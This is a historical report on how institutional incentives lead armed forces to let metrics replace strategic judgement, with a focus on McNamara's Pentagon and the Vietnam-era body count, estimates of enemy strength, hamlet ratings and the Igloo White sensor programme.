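# Why armed forces let data and algorithms stand in for strategic judgement: the institutional incentives

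## What does it mean for data to replace strategic judgement?

Armed forces count the sorties they fly, the targets they strike, the soldiers they train and the enemy fighters they kill. Commanders need these counts to run a war, and software now gathers them faster than any staff could. The problem arises when a government relies on them alone to decide whether its war is achieving anything. Critics accused the United States of doing this in Vietnam, and later critics have made the same charge about Afghanistan and about the targeting software in recent Middle Eastern wars. Judging whether the charge is fair, and why capable organisations would keep making this mistake, requires a few distinctions that casual talk about "data" tends to blur.

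### Strategic judgement and the levels of war

Strategic judgement means deciding which political ends are worth pursuing by force, what means to use, and what losses and risks to accept, when the evidence is incomplete and the enemy reacts. President John F. Kennedy faced such a decision in October 1962, after American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear-missile sites in Cuba. Some of his advisers wanted air strikes, some an invasion, and others a naval blockade. Kennedy chose the blockade and bargained with the Soviet government while the ships took up position, and the Soviets withdrew the missiles.

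Analysts could count launchers in the photographs and estimate when crews would have them ready. Even a more accurate count would not have shown how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would respond to a strike that killed Soviet soldiers, or how much risk of nuclear war was worth taking to remove the missiles.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff use the quarantine as an example of "coercive diplomacy" in *Joint Doctrine Note 2-19 Strategy* (2019), a guide for the American officers who draft military strategy. They warn that such coercion depends on reading the enemy's will accurately, because the enemy decides whether to comply and may endure more pain than the coercer expected. They reduce any strategy to four questions: what ends it seeks, in what ways, with what means and at what risk. They want strategy to rest partly on "the arithmetic of available resources", but they call military strategy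 "fundamentally about choices" and argue that there is too much uncertainty at this level for any strategy to take cause and effect for granted.

Officers divide war into tactical, operational and strategic levels, and the Cuban case illustrates all three. How a destroyer's crew hails, stops and searches a freighter is a tactical matter. Arranging ships and aircraft over a wide stretch of ocean so that the separate searches add up to a blockade is an operational matter, which is the level of campaigns. Whether to blockade at all, rather than bomb or negotiate, is a strategic decision.

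Good numbers are easiest to get at the tactical level. Tactical events are frequent and short and have visible results, so a navy can learn a lot from its record of interceptions, whereas a government makes a decision like Kennedy's only once. Tactical success also does not guarantee strategic success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that good tactical execution "cannot substitute for sound strategy and policy". In *Modern Solution, Ancient Problem*, the US Air Force captain and decision researcher DeWees (2018) retells a probably apocryphal conversation in which an American colonel tells a Vietnamese colonel that his side never lost to the Vietnamese on the battlefield, and the Vietnamese colonel replies that this may be true but is irrelevant.

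### Evidence or answer

In this report, substitution means treating a measurement or an algorithmic output as the answer to a strategic question, instead of as evidence bearing on it. When air force planners told Kennedy that even a large strike might not destroy every missile, he took their estimate as evidence of the strike's risk and weighed it alongside things that nobody could count. It would have been substitution if he had let the share of launchers that a strike could destroy decide whether to strike.

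The same figure can serve in either way, so a wall of dashboards in a headquarters proves nothing. Substitution shows in how people behave around the figure, and an outsider can look for three signs:

1. The measure becomes the goal. Commanders plan operations to raise the figure, and a plan that would help the war but leave the figure flat has trouble winning approval.
2. People who question the measure lose influence. Superiors stop asking for their briefings or move them elsewhere, while colleagues who report in the favoured units get a hearing.
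3. No one can say what result would show the strategy failing. If a rise in enemy attacks means that the enemy is desperate, and a fall means that the enemy is beaten, the number of attacks can never count against the strategy.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A navy clearing a minefield is right to organise its work around the number of mines cleared, and a sceptic may lose influence because they were wrong. The last sign is harder to excuse and the easiest to check, because anyone can ask a commander in advance which figures would prompt a change of course. An organisation that shows all three signs is probably letting data replace judgement rather than inform it.

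### Proxies, outputs and outcomes

A proxy measure is something countable that stands for something hard to observe, as when an army counts enemy dead to measure progress towards victory. Using proxies is legitimate. Doctors take a patient's temperature, for example, because an infection is hard to see. But a proxy is only as reliable as its link to the thing it stands for, and in war that link can break without anyone noticing.

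Data is most likely to mislead a headquarters when it measures outputs rather than outcomes. An output is what a force does, such as striking targets or training soldiers, and an outcome is what changes as a result. If foreign advisers put ten thousand recruits through a course, the graduates are an output, and whether they fight after the advisers go home is the outcome. A headquarters can count the graduates from its own records every week, but whether they fight depends on the enemy, their pay and the government they serve, and it may take years to find out.

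DeWees argues that nobody can fully answer the question "What effect?" because an effect is a change in an adversary's intentions, which are inside other people's heads. One bomb on an insurgent position affects the survivors, people who saw it fall from a distance and people who heard about it later, and their shock may have turned into something else a week afterwards. Frightened people see more risk and feel less in control, which may persuade them to stop fighting, while angry people see less risk and want retribution. Attackers tend to overestimate the fear they cause and underestimate the anger, and nobody can tell from a count of bombs on target which of the two the bombs caused.

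DeWees proposes more measurement as the remedy. Algorithms trained on voices, faces and written text could estimate fear and anger across a wider area and a longer period than any officer could watch, and they would not skew the estimates to please a superior. The proposal is reasonable, and it fits poorly with the view that numbers are the whole problem. Yet an anger score would still be a proxy, and although it would be closer to the outcome than a bomb count is, a headquarters could still mistake it for the outcome itself. DeWees partly concedes this point, noting that unbiased use of the measurement would depend on the human decision-maker.

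### The McNamara fallacy

The best-known name for the error is the "McNamara fallacy", after Robert McNamara, who rose to the presidency of the Ford Motor Company on his command of figures and then ran the Pentagon from 1961 to 1968. The name comes from Daniel Yankelovich, a pollster and marketing researcher, who described the fallacy in a speech to a marketing conference in New York in October 1971. The magazine *Sales Management* published his argument the next month.

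Yankelovich said that when a problem is full of intangibles, people measure only the aspects that are easy to quantify, either because the rest is hard to measure or because they assume it cannot matter much. Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces the passage, which describes four steps, each worse than the last. The first, measuring whatever is easy to measure, is "ok as far as it goes". The second, disregarding the rest or giving it an arbitrary number, is "artificial and misleading". The third, presuming that what is hard to measure is unimportant, is "blindness", and the fourth, saying that it does not exist, is "suicide".

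Yankelovich did not object to the first step, and he aimed the whole passage at people who apply McNamara's discipline "too literally". Later writers usually attach the phrase to Vietnam, but according to the illustrator Jono, in *The McNamara Fallacy*, Yankelovich drew on his own work for Ford in McNamara's time. He had researched both who bought small cars and what small cars meant to people. As the company assessed the findings, the material on meaning dropped out and the less significant demographic figures stayed in. Yankelovich also called McNamara "a brilliant and dedicated man", and he was describing a habit that a clever and conscientious manager can fall into.

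### What rewards do to a measure

Yankelovich's fallacy concerns what a decision-maker leaves out, so even counting honestly would not fix it. A separate problem begins once people know their superiors are judging them by the count.

In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

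Suppose that battalions which patrol more also hold quieter districts, because energetic commanders both patrol more and spend long hours with village elders. Headquarters notices the pattern and starts to rank battalions by patrols. A commander who had split a hundred hours a week evenly between patrols and elders now gives ninety to patrols and ten to elders. His conversations with the elders did much to keep the district quiet, so the district gets worse while headquarters receives accurate reports that patrols are rising.

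Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, went further in a 1976 paper on planned social change. According to Campbell's law, the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it monitors. Two civilian cases show the difference between corrupting an indicator and distorting the process. When airlines began to receive punctuality scores in the 1980s, they lengthened their scheduled flight times, so the score lost meaning but passengers travelled much as before. When American authorities published survival rates for heart surgeons, some surgeons turned away the sickest patients, so the indicator changed who got an operation. Campbell's own examples included school tests and the count of enemy dead in Vietnam.

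Both laws describe tendencies, and how strongly they apply depends on the consequences attached to the number. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's online journal, distinguishes two uses of the same data. When a police department uses crime reports for diagnosis, such as deciding where to send patrol cars, officers have good reason to want the reports to be accurate. When managers use the reports to reward and punish, officers start trying to improve the reported figures.

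### Why a superior rewards what can be seen

An institutional incentive is a reward or penalty that comes with a post, a rule or a budget, whoever holds the post. A practical test for one is whether a new commander in the same job drifts towards the same conduct as the last, and whether that conduct changes when the rule changes.

Economists explain the pull towards measurable conduct with the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who knows more about the work and has slightly different goals. Military hierarchies are long chains of such pairs. A president relies on a defence secretary, who relies on a theatre commander, who relies on battalion commanders, so everyone in the middle is both an agent and a principal.

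Good strategic judgement is among the hardest things for a superior to assess. A superior sees the result more clearly than the reasoning, but luck and the enemy also shape the result, so it is an unreliable guide to whether the decision was sound. Much of the result appears only after the officer responsible has moved to another job, and some of the best judgements are decisions not to act, which leave nothing to observe. The superior must still promote someone and fund something this year, and so rewards what is visible, such as activity, completed programmes or rising figures. Subordinates who want to advance then produce more of it.

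This can happen even when everyone in that chain is sensible and honest. A superior can avoid it by questioning subordinates about their reasoning or asking their peers, but both take more time and expertise than reading a table of figures.

Three institutional incentives might push armed forces from using data as evidence to letting it replace judgement. The first is political, since leaders must show voters and legislators proof of progress, often before the next election or budget vote. The second is career advancement, because promotion and reporting systems favour what a superior can count. The third is procurement, which may favour a technical system with a price and a delivery date over linguists and regional specialists, whose value emerges late and on no fixed schedule.

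### Rival explanations

The same conduct could also come from leaders' sincere belief that enough sensors and computing power will make war predictable. Even people who gain no promotion or contract from that belief would hold it. There are good reasons to think the belief is mistaken, though it could still influence behaviour as strongly as a correct one. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* allows that machines may replace human decision-makers where a problem is well defined and relevant data is plentiful, but finds such situations rare in military affairs. An enemy can also counter an accurate prediction by changing the problem.

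Real military need is a stronger challenge to the view that incentives are to blame. Programmable Mutter's *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war* argues that modern armies win by coordinating a huge number of separate decisions, so they cannot do without bureaucracy, however wasteful it looks. Software that moves information through the bureaucracy is clearly useful. For instance, it can help to remove secret sources and methods from documents before officers share them with allies. On this view, US commands might use the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built platform on which they combine data and manage targets, simply because it helps. But need explains why an armed force adopts a tool much better than it explains why the force keeps relying on a measure that has stopped helping. Programmable Mutter also warns that error can become part of the routine once a bureaucracy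 uses such tools.

Individual psychology might account for the rest. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman found that people who face a very hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. DeWees lists the easy questions that replace "What effect?": what do I want the effect to be, how would a stereotyped enemy react, and what can I see here and now? None of these requires a number, so an experienced officer going by instinct can make the substitution as readily as an analyst with a spreadsheet, and removing the spreadsheet would not prevent it. Management researchers call the version with numbers surrogation, in which managers treat a measure as if it were the thing it represents.

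If psychology alone explained the error, people with nothing at stake would make it about as often as people whose promotion depends on the figure, and changing the promotion rules would make little difference. Psychology and institutional incentives can also work together. One of the easy questions DeWees includes concerns the organisation as much as the mind: "What does my boss want the effect to be?"

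## What happened when the Vietnam War was managed by numbers?

When Robert McNamara took over the Pentagon in January 1961, its leaders had no good way to compare one weapon with another. The Army, Navy and Air Force each planned for the war it expected and asked for the weapons to fight it. That year the Navy briefed McNamara on how many Polaris nuclear-missile submarines the country should buy. Its officers calculated the number from the targets and the odds of destroying them. They never mentioned the Air Force, although it then commanded most of the country's strategic nuclear weapons.

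In *Oral History Transcript* (1968), the economist Alain Enthoven gives that briefing as an example of what the new secretary set out to stop. Enthoven had come from the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force, and went on to run the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office. Numbers were useful there, but they worked much worse once officials used them to judge how the war in Vietnam was going.

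### How PPBS compared weapons

Before 1961 the Pentagon's budget listed spending by type, such as pay, operations, procurement and research. The secretary of defense could look up the total for pay but not the amount spent on deterring a nuclear attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended forces and the comptroller's office recommended budgets, but neither said which forces the budgets would pay for.

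McNamara's comptroller, Charles Hitch, who had been Enthoven's superior at RAND, set out to connect military planning with budgeting through the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS), the predecessor of today's PPBE. In planning, officials decided what the forces had to be able to do. In programming, they grouped forces by mission, regardless of which service owned them, and added up the full cost over several years instead of just the first year's cost. In budgeting, they turned the coming year of the programme into a request to Congress. Polaris submarines and Air Force bombers were now grouped together, so the secretary could ask which did the job for less.

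Systems analysts stated an objective in measurable terms, listed the ways to reach it and compared their costs. In *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*, a mid-1980s American Heritage interview, Enthoven describes the B-70, a bomber the Air Force wanted because it would fly higher and faster than the last one. RAND's analysts had asked what such bombers were for. If the purpose was to deter a Soviet attack, the United States needed weapons that would survive one, and bombers parked on a few airfields probably would not. The Air Force lost the argument, and McNamara sped up production of Polaris and of Minuteman missiles in concrete silos.

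To work out how many missiles were needed, analysts plotted targets destroyed against dollars spent. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens, because eventually there are no targets left worth hitting. Officials still had to decide how much destruction would deter the Soviet Union, and they settled on a quarter or slightly less of its population and half of its industry. The State Department's *102. Editorial Note* attributes this threshold to the secretary's judgement.

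Enthoven insisted that analysis should serve judgement, not replace it. He and the Army secretary once went through the rival calculations for a system to shoot down Soviet missiles, on orders from McNamara to write down every disagreement that arithmetic could not settle. They began with dozens of disagreements. Much of the quarrel concerned an Army plan to abandon some cities at the last minute to save others, but calculations with and without the plan gave similar results. Whether the Soviet Union would respond with decoys and multiple warheads made an enormous difference, but the Army had not listed this as an assumption. It had taken its figures for Soviet forces from the official intelligence estimates, which were based on the assumption that the United States would build no such defence. Enthoven gave McNamara results with and without a Soviet response, and thought that the likelihood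 of a response could not be calculated.

McNamara also insisted on seeing every study the services produced. Enthoven had advised against it, fearing that officers would pressure the people doing the studies to distort them. McNamara replied that preventing this was Enthoven's job. In Washington, then, critics of the numbers had access to the same data, and McNamara wanted to hear from them.

### From buying weapons to judging a war

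Vietnam had no front line that staffs could follow on a map. The Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, mostly avoided holding ground, so staffs could not judge who was winning by the cities captured. The historian Edwin Moïse, in *The War in Numbers*, thinks the American turn to statistics was perhaps inevitable. McNamara was eager for statistics and could remember a startling number of them. In May 1962 he told the reporter Neil Sheehan that "every quantitative measure we have shows we're winning this war". *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, by the former CIA officer Harold Ford, includes the remark among many similar forecasts of success.

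American officials were most accurate when they measured their own side's outputs, such as fortified hamlets built and supplies delivered. Trying to increase these outputs could make the outcome worse. In 1964 American advisers began to rate South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. The crews moved to crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, and spent less time in waters where they were more likely to find the enemy.

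In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau argued that the war was going badly, using the kind of statistics that McNamara trusted. He was furious, and asked the secretary of state to make sure that nothing like it happened again. By December he was admitting that the bureau's conclusion was right, and he stopped pressing for favourable figures. General Paul Harkins, the American commander in Saigon, kept pressing for them until he left in June 1964.

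A month after General William Westmoreland replaced General Paul Harkins, the command substantially raised its estimate of Viet Cong strength. Officials said they were belatedly counting units they had suspected existed for years. The change of commander helped for a while, but within three years Westmoreland was holding the estimates down himself. Moïse also doubts that McNamara was essential to this, since military briefings stayed heavy with statistics long after he left. This suggests that the problem lay in the posts as well as in the people who held them.

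### The body count and the crossover point

President Lyndon Johnson sent large combat forces to South Vietnam from 1965 but never allowed a large-scale ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos. The American headquarters, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), therefore put much of its hope in attrition. MACV used the term "crossover point" for the moment when the enemy began losing soldiers faster than it could replace them through recruits and reinforcements. From then on the enemy force would shrink, and it might eventually give up. In mid-1967 MACV's staff predicted that the crossover point was near.

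Soldiers estimated L by counting bodies after a fight. For every hundred dead, MACV added 28 to allow for men who later died of wounds or were permanently disabled, and by 1967 it was adding 35. At that rate, an officer who invented a hundred bodies added 135 losses to the official total.

Officers had reason to invent body counts, because MACV pressed its units for high numbers and failing to report them hurt an officer's chances of promotion. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled superiors telling him over the radio to make up a number if he did not have one. In a 1970 Army study quoted in the encyclopedia article *Vietnam War body count controversy*, junior officers described quotas and orders to go out and recount until they had enough.

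The best-known evidence from higher ranks comes from Douglas Kinnard, a brigadier general who had been chief of operations analysis on MACV's operations staff and later became a political scientist. According to Frank Jones of the US Army War College, Kinnard sent 60 questions in 1974 to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. He promised them anonymity, and 64 per cent, or about 110, replied. Of these, 61 per cent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 per cent called the kill ratio a misleading way to estimate progress. The Italian Army major Vincenzo Gallitelli (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that only 2 per cent thought the body count an effective measure of success.

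The generals answered after American combat troops had left, when it was easy to disown an unpopular statistic, and a third of those Kinnard approached did not reply. Kinnard later quoted the main result as "grossly exaggerated", which is stronger than Jones's wording. Still, these men had run the system and had little to gain by calling it false. Kinnard had also seen the pressure at first hand. His obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), recounts that he overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders were not hard to find, implying that the colonel could be replaced.

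Some commanders resisted the body count. General Frederick Weyand, who later became the Army's chief of staff, told an interviewer that he did not know his division's count and did not much care, according to HistoryNet. Others embraced it. In Operation Speedy Express, Major General Julian Ewell's 9th Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen reported dead. Officials who had spent years trying to win over the local population were furious at the damage, according to *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Jon Askonas, 2017), but Westmoreland's successor promoted Ewell.

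### Were the totals wrong?

For a time, scholars assumed that MACV had greatly exaggerated the enemy's losses. The political scientist Guenter Lewy reported in *America in Vietnam* (1978) that Pentagon officials thought the count should be cut by 30 per cent. He then assumed that a third of the remaining dead were civilians, and estimated that roughly 444,000 communist soldiers had been killed, compared with the official total of about 950,000.

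The Vietnamese government has since put communist military losses at 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing for the whole war. These round numbers are probably rough estimates, and they include deaths from disease, but they fit the American claim of 851,000 killed between 1965 and 1972 better than they fit Lewy's figure. Moïse explains how so many false reports could add up to a plausible total. American artillery and aircraft killed many soldiers whom nobody counted, and the communists carried off many of their dead, so the bodies that officers invented roughly offset the deaths they missed. Askonas thinks the overall error was no more than 15 or 20 per cent.

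The reporting was still unreliable. Two large errors happened to cancel out across the country, but they would not have cancelled out for a single battalion or province, where a commander needed to know what his operations had achieved. Even with a perfect count of L, the theory would have had a problem, because the communists had considerable control over their losses.

Enthoven's office pointed this out at the time. In a May 1967 memorandum that later appeared in the Pentagon Papers, the leaked official history of the war, he told McNamara that the enemy started most of the fights. Communist losses rose and fell with how often the Communists chose to attack, and he estimated that they could hold their losses to about 2,000 a week however many troops the Americans sent. A larger American force would therefore do little to bring the crossover closer.

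The communists were also willing to lose far more people than MACV had expected. American intelligence agencies wrote in *SNIE 14.3 69* (1969) that heavy casualties had made communist forces less effective, but that those forces had kept up their numbers over the previous year. Attrition was not producing the steady shrinkage that the strategy required.

### The argument over enemy strength

The remaining term in the arithmetic was S, the number of enemies at the start. In mid-1967 MACV's published total was 297,000. Its analysts tracked regular combat troops unit by unit, with fair success. They had done almost no research on village guerrillas, part-time militia and political organisers, yet they reported exact figures for them. MACV gave the number of political organisers as 39,175 from January 1966 to October 1967. Its figure for guerrillas and militia stayed at 112,760 for seventeen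 months of heavy fighting.

By May 1967 MACV's own intelligence chief, Major General Joseph McChristian, had better estimates ready. They would have doubled the count of political organisers and raised the count of guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, and blocked the change. The CIA analyst Sam Adams had already concluded that the true total was 600,000, and several of his colleagues favoured about 500,000.

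Ford describes how the two organisations tried to agree. In August Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, warned that counting the militia would lift the total above 420,000. He said reporters, who had heard 299,000, would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion", and he proposed leaving the militia out. In September a CIA team under George Carver flew to Saigon, and Carver cabled home that MACV was evidently under orders to stay below 300,000. One of Carver's colleagues later recalled that Robert Komer, who ran the programme to secure the countryside, told Carver at dinner that the true figure did not matter.

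After three days of argument Carver gave way. The parties agreed on 249,000, listed 85,000 political organisers separately and gave no number for the militia. The estimate sent to the president in November was lower again, with at most 208,000 soldiers and guerrillas. The previous year's figure had been between 285,000 and 305,000, so a hurried reader would have thought the enemy had lost nearly 100,000 people. The text explained that the categories had changed, but the new total appeared in the conclusions at the front. The estimate was issued just as the White House was mounting a public campaign to show progress.

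MACV had an arguable case. Villagers who kept watch or dug traps in the evenings were not soldiers in any ordinary sense, and their numbers were uncertain. Carver continued to defend the compromise, and thought the communists' failure to follow up their 1968 offensive proved it about right. Ford spent most of his career at the CIA and wrote his history for the agency. But two officers who had upheld MACV's figure, Colonels Gaines Hawkins and Daniel Graham, admitted privately that they had not believed it.

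MACV also undercounted full-time troops. The dispute about part-time militia cannot explain this, because everybody agreed that full-time troops should count. On 31 January 1968, as the communists launched the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks on towns and bases across South Vietnam, MACV listed 55,744 soldiers in North Vietnamese units in the South. Within a month its analysts quietly raised the January figure to 77,800, and by July they had raised it to 93,501, which meant the original count had missed two soldiers in five. Moïse argues that honest figures might have led commanders to take warnings of an offensive more seriously.

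McNamara was among the sceptics by then. In April 1967 he had taken the unusual step of asking the CIA, a civilian agency, for regular estimates of enemy strength that did not depend on MACV, so he is hard to blame for blind faith in statistics. He had demanded figures for years, but when he came to doubt them he could not easily get better ones adopted.

### Grading the hamlets

The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began reporting in 1967, measured who controlled the countryside, which was closer to the purpose of the war. American district advisers graded every hamlet each month on eighteen indicators, half for security and half for development. A computer in Saigon averaged the grades into a single letter. In an A hamlet, the government had practically eliminated the Viet Cong and provided schools and health care. B and C meant reasonable security, D meant a strong Viet Cong presence at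 night, and E meant that the Viet Cong dominated the night and government programmes achieved little even by day. Hamlets wholly under Viet Cong control had their own category.

The computer also held each hamlet's map coordinates and population. Staff officers could print the letters on a map, or add up the A, B and C hamlets and announce that the government controlled a certain share of the country. That share depended on whether they counted hamlets or people, and a briefer could truthfully report either. According to the totals in Moïse, 4,700 of 11,830 hamlets (40 per cent) were graded A, B or C in January 1967, but they held 55 per cent of the people because secure hamlets tended to be larger.

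| Date | Hamlets graded A, B or C | People in those hamlets |
|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 40% | 55% |
| January 1968 | 45% | 62% |
| May 1968 | 40% | 56% |
| January 1969 | 60% | 70% |
| January 1970 | 81% | 90% (including towns) |

The grades tended to be too high. American and Vietnamese officers could influence them, and their careers benefited when their districts seemed to improve. Some communities had been under Viet Cong rule for so long that the South Vietnamese government no longer listed them as hamlets, so they dropped out of the calculation. In May 1968 more than a thousand other hamlets had no grade, in most cases probably because nobody had evaluated them.

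Moïse nonetheless considers the system more realistic than either the body count or the estimates of enemy strength. It registered a real setback after Tet, when the share of secure hamlets fell to its level at the start of 1967. The large gains of 1969 were also real, though shallow. The government had decided to establish light control over as many hamlets as possible before strengthening its hold on any, and by early 1970 fewer than 4 per cent had reached grade A. An official who saw only the combined percentage would have missed that choice.

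### Igloo White and the missing trucks

North Vietnam moved soldiers and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through Laos. From late 1967 American aircraft scattered microphones and ground-vibration sensors along it, in a programme the Air Force called Igloo White. Circling aircraft relayed the signals to a computer centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Analysts there worked out where a convoy was heading and how fast, and directed bombers and gunships to meet it. By Moïse's figures, the bombing of southern Laos grew from 65,434 tons in 1966 to 433,365 tons in 1969.

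The Air Force judged the campaign by the number of trucks it hit, and for the dry season of 1970–71 it claimed more than 20,000 destroyed or damaged. Crews usually made these claims at night, based on an explosion or a fire. Reconnaissance aircraft seldom found the wrecks the next day, and airmen joked that a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" cleared the road before dawn. Intelligence officers in Washington discounted the totals heavily.

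The sensors may well have detected trucks reliably, but they could not distinguish a destroyed truck from a damaged one that a driver would soon repair. That judgement came from the crew's own report, so the most important part of a seemingly automatic count depended on human guesses. The campaign was meant to starve communist forces in the South of supplies, and truck losses were only an indirect measure of that. In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam still attacked there with tanks and heavy artillery.

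### Competing explanations

McNamara's trust in data partly explains why the Vietnam War was managed by numbers, especially in the early 1960s. The essayist Stephen Pimentel (2025) gives the popular account, in which a brilliant manager treated the war like a factory and his data missed the loyalties and politics that decided it. That account does not explain why statistics flourished after McNamara left, or why he was asking for second opinions in 1967 while the generals defended the official numbers.

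The historian Gregory Daddis offers a different diagnosis in *No Sure Victory* (2011). As Askonas explains in an essay that draws on the book, MACV collected more than 180 measures rather than fixating on the body count, and its computers in Saigon processed them day and night. But it lacked a strategy definite enough to determine which measures mattered. The archives confirm the large number of measures. A single CIA file, *Vietnam Statistics Sep-Dec 67* (1967), lists charts of desertions, defections, sabotage, bombing sorties, weapons losses and several kinds of casualty ratio. Kinnard's survey offers some support for the argument about strategy, since 68 per cent of the generals he surveyed thought the war's objectives had been less clear than they might have been, or plainly fuzzy.

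In *Strategic Assessment in War* (1997), the political scientist Scott Gartner argues that organisations cannot act on all the information they collect. Each watches one or a few dominant indicators and reconsiders its strategy when those change sharply. Two organisations with different indicators can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same battle. Tet fits this argument well. Officers who followed enemy deaths saw a communist disaster, while civilians who followed American deaths saw 2,124 in February 1968, up from 662 a year earlier.

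Gartner and Daddis disagree less than they seem to, because a headquarters can collect 180 measures while its battalions are judged by one. Askonas makes a similar distinction. Westmoreland's staff knew that the body count had flaws and looked at much else, but a field officer with six or twelve months in command had time to raise his body count and not to transform a province's politics. The damage was therefore probably greatest at the level where officers both reported the body count and depended on it.

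In *The Perfect War* (1986), the sociologist James William Gibson argues that American leaders fought a "technowar", treating war as a kind of industrial production with enemy dead as the product. In his view, they assumed that the side with more technology and better management had to win, and they gave little weight to soldiers and villagers whose experience contradicted the reports. Igloo White fits this description well. But Gibson makes the system sound more uniform than it was. Some of its sharpest critics were analysts inside the government, and they usually used numbers to make their case.

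Enthoven was one of them, and he rejected the idea that Vietnam discredited his methods. He said in 1968 that his work concerned future forces, that analysis hardly entered into military operations, and that the Pentagon's failures had mostly come from too little analysis. In the later interview with American Heritage, he said more bluntly that Westmoreland had not thought he needed a rigorous study of which operations worked, just as many surgeons don't want one of their surgery, because both might learn that what they were doing was ineffective.

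The records partly support him. His office did study the war, and it published fifty issues of a report on Southeast Asia between January 1967 and January 1972. The Department of Defense collected them in twelve volumes, which include MACV's rebuttal to a paper on commanders' experience and battle deaths. But the analysts were only reporting on the war, which MACV was running.

Enthoven was defending his own record, and his work was less separate from the war than he suggested. In 1966 he flew to Hawaii about once a month to check that factories were making enough bombs for Vietnam. His claim also fits his office better than it fits McNamara, who had authority over both the analysts and the generals. In disputes over weapons, McNamara had insisted from the start that someone independent check the services' studies. But he did not ask the CIA for a private assessment of the enemy's will to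 fight until 1966, or for its own count of enemy forces until April 1967. By the end of 1966, the United States already had 385,300 troops in South Vietnam.

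## Why do political leaders ask armed forces for figures and charts?

McNamara wanted figures partly to find out how the war in Vietnam was going. President Johnson also needed them to persuade others. Public support for the war fell below 50 per cent for the first time during his presidency, according to DocsTeach, the US National Archives' teaching site. In October 1967, nearly 100,000 people joined a march on the Pentagon. Congress controlled the money for the war, and a presidential election was a year away.

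An elected leader who sends troops abroad has to keep justifying the war to legislators and voters, who can end it. Even the leader, who knows more about the war than they do, cannot directly observe the military's work, because the war is far away, much of the information is secret, and the officers who explain it are the people whose performance is in question.

The leader therefore looks for evidence that is short enough for a speech or a hearing and can be compared with last year's, so that people can see change. The evidence must also be defensible, so it should seem to come from a procedure rather than from the opinion of a politician seeking election. A chart of enemy strength easily meets all these requirements, but a general's careful account of the politics of one province meets none of them.

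Once the leader quotes a figure in public, Campbell's law applies to it. Reporters and opponents will notice if the figure worsens, and the officers who compile it come under pressure to protect it. A president who sincerely wants the truth about a war can still create this pressure by having to defend the war on television.

### Why distrust produces numerical rules

The best-known explanation of why officials turn to numbers is in the historian Theodore Porter's book *Trust in Numbers* (1995). His article *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), which restates the book's argument, traces the habit to distrust rather than to imitation of physicists or to experts using calculation to seize power. Porter calls quantification "a technology of distance". People in a close-knit group can rely on one another's unwritten judgement, but officials who must satisfy strangers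 bind themselves to explicit rules that an outsider can check.

One of Porter's main examples is the Army Corps of Engineers, a branch of the US Army that builds dams and waterways. Early in the twentieth century, he recounts in *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people usually accepted the Corps's estimates on its authority alone. In 1936 Congress required the Corps by law to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could go ahead. The sums involved grew, and so did the opposition. Electricity companies and railways, which disliked competition from public dams and canals, sent representatives to congressional hearings to ask how the Corps had predicted freight traffic and what interest rates it had assumed.

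The Corps had more trouble with a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice between them depend on whether the dam would do more for irrigation or for flood control. Each agency measured the benefits by its own method, and their answers contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the public fight lasted more than a decade. Officials concluded that only uniform methods could prevent another such fight, and both agencies lost some freedom to plan as they saw fit.

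Porter infers that officials usually adopt strict numerical rules when their position is weak. In the 1920s and 1930s, American accountants argued that a company's figures could mislead without an expert's interpretation. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in the accounts, so they pressed for standard categories that left little room for opinion, and they largely prevailed. On this argument, a general in an unpopular war has to support claims of progress with charts because the public will not accept his word alone, as it would from a general it trusted completely.

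The argument fits war only in part. Military commands do face distrustful outsiders. But the Corps had to explain its methods because the railways could count freight themselves and hire their own economists. In Vietnam, nobody outside the government could count the Viet Cong, and the command being judged collected most of the data and kept much of it secret. Wartime figures can therefore look like the product of an impersonal rule without the hostile questioning that gave the Corps's rules their force.

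### The campaign to show progress in 1967

Johnson's officials had favourable statistics. The *Pentagon Papers* say that the indicators at the end of 1966 had shown great progress, "quantitatively, anyway". But during 1967 journalists and politicians began to call the war a stalemate, and that autumn the administration set out to change their minds.

The New York Times' *Lyndon Johnson's War Propaganda* (2017) describes a weekly meeting, chaired by the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, where officials from several agencies decided how to publicise American successes. George Allen, who sometimes attended for the CIA, later said that the group gave "no consideration" to objective truth and showed surprisingly little concern about whether people would believe it. MACV supplied most of the campaign's material.

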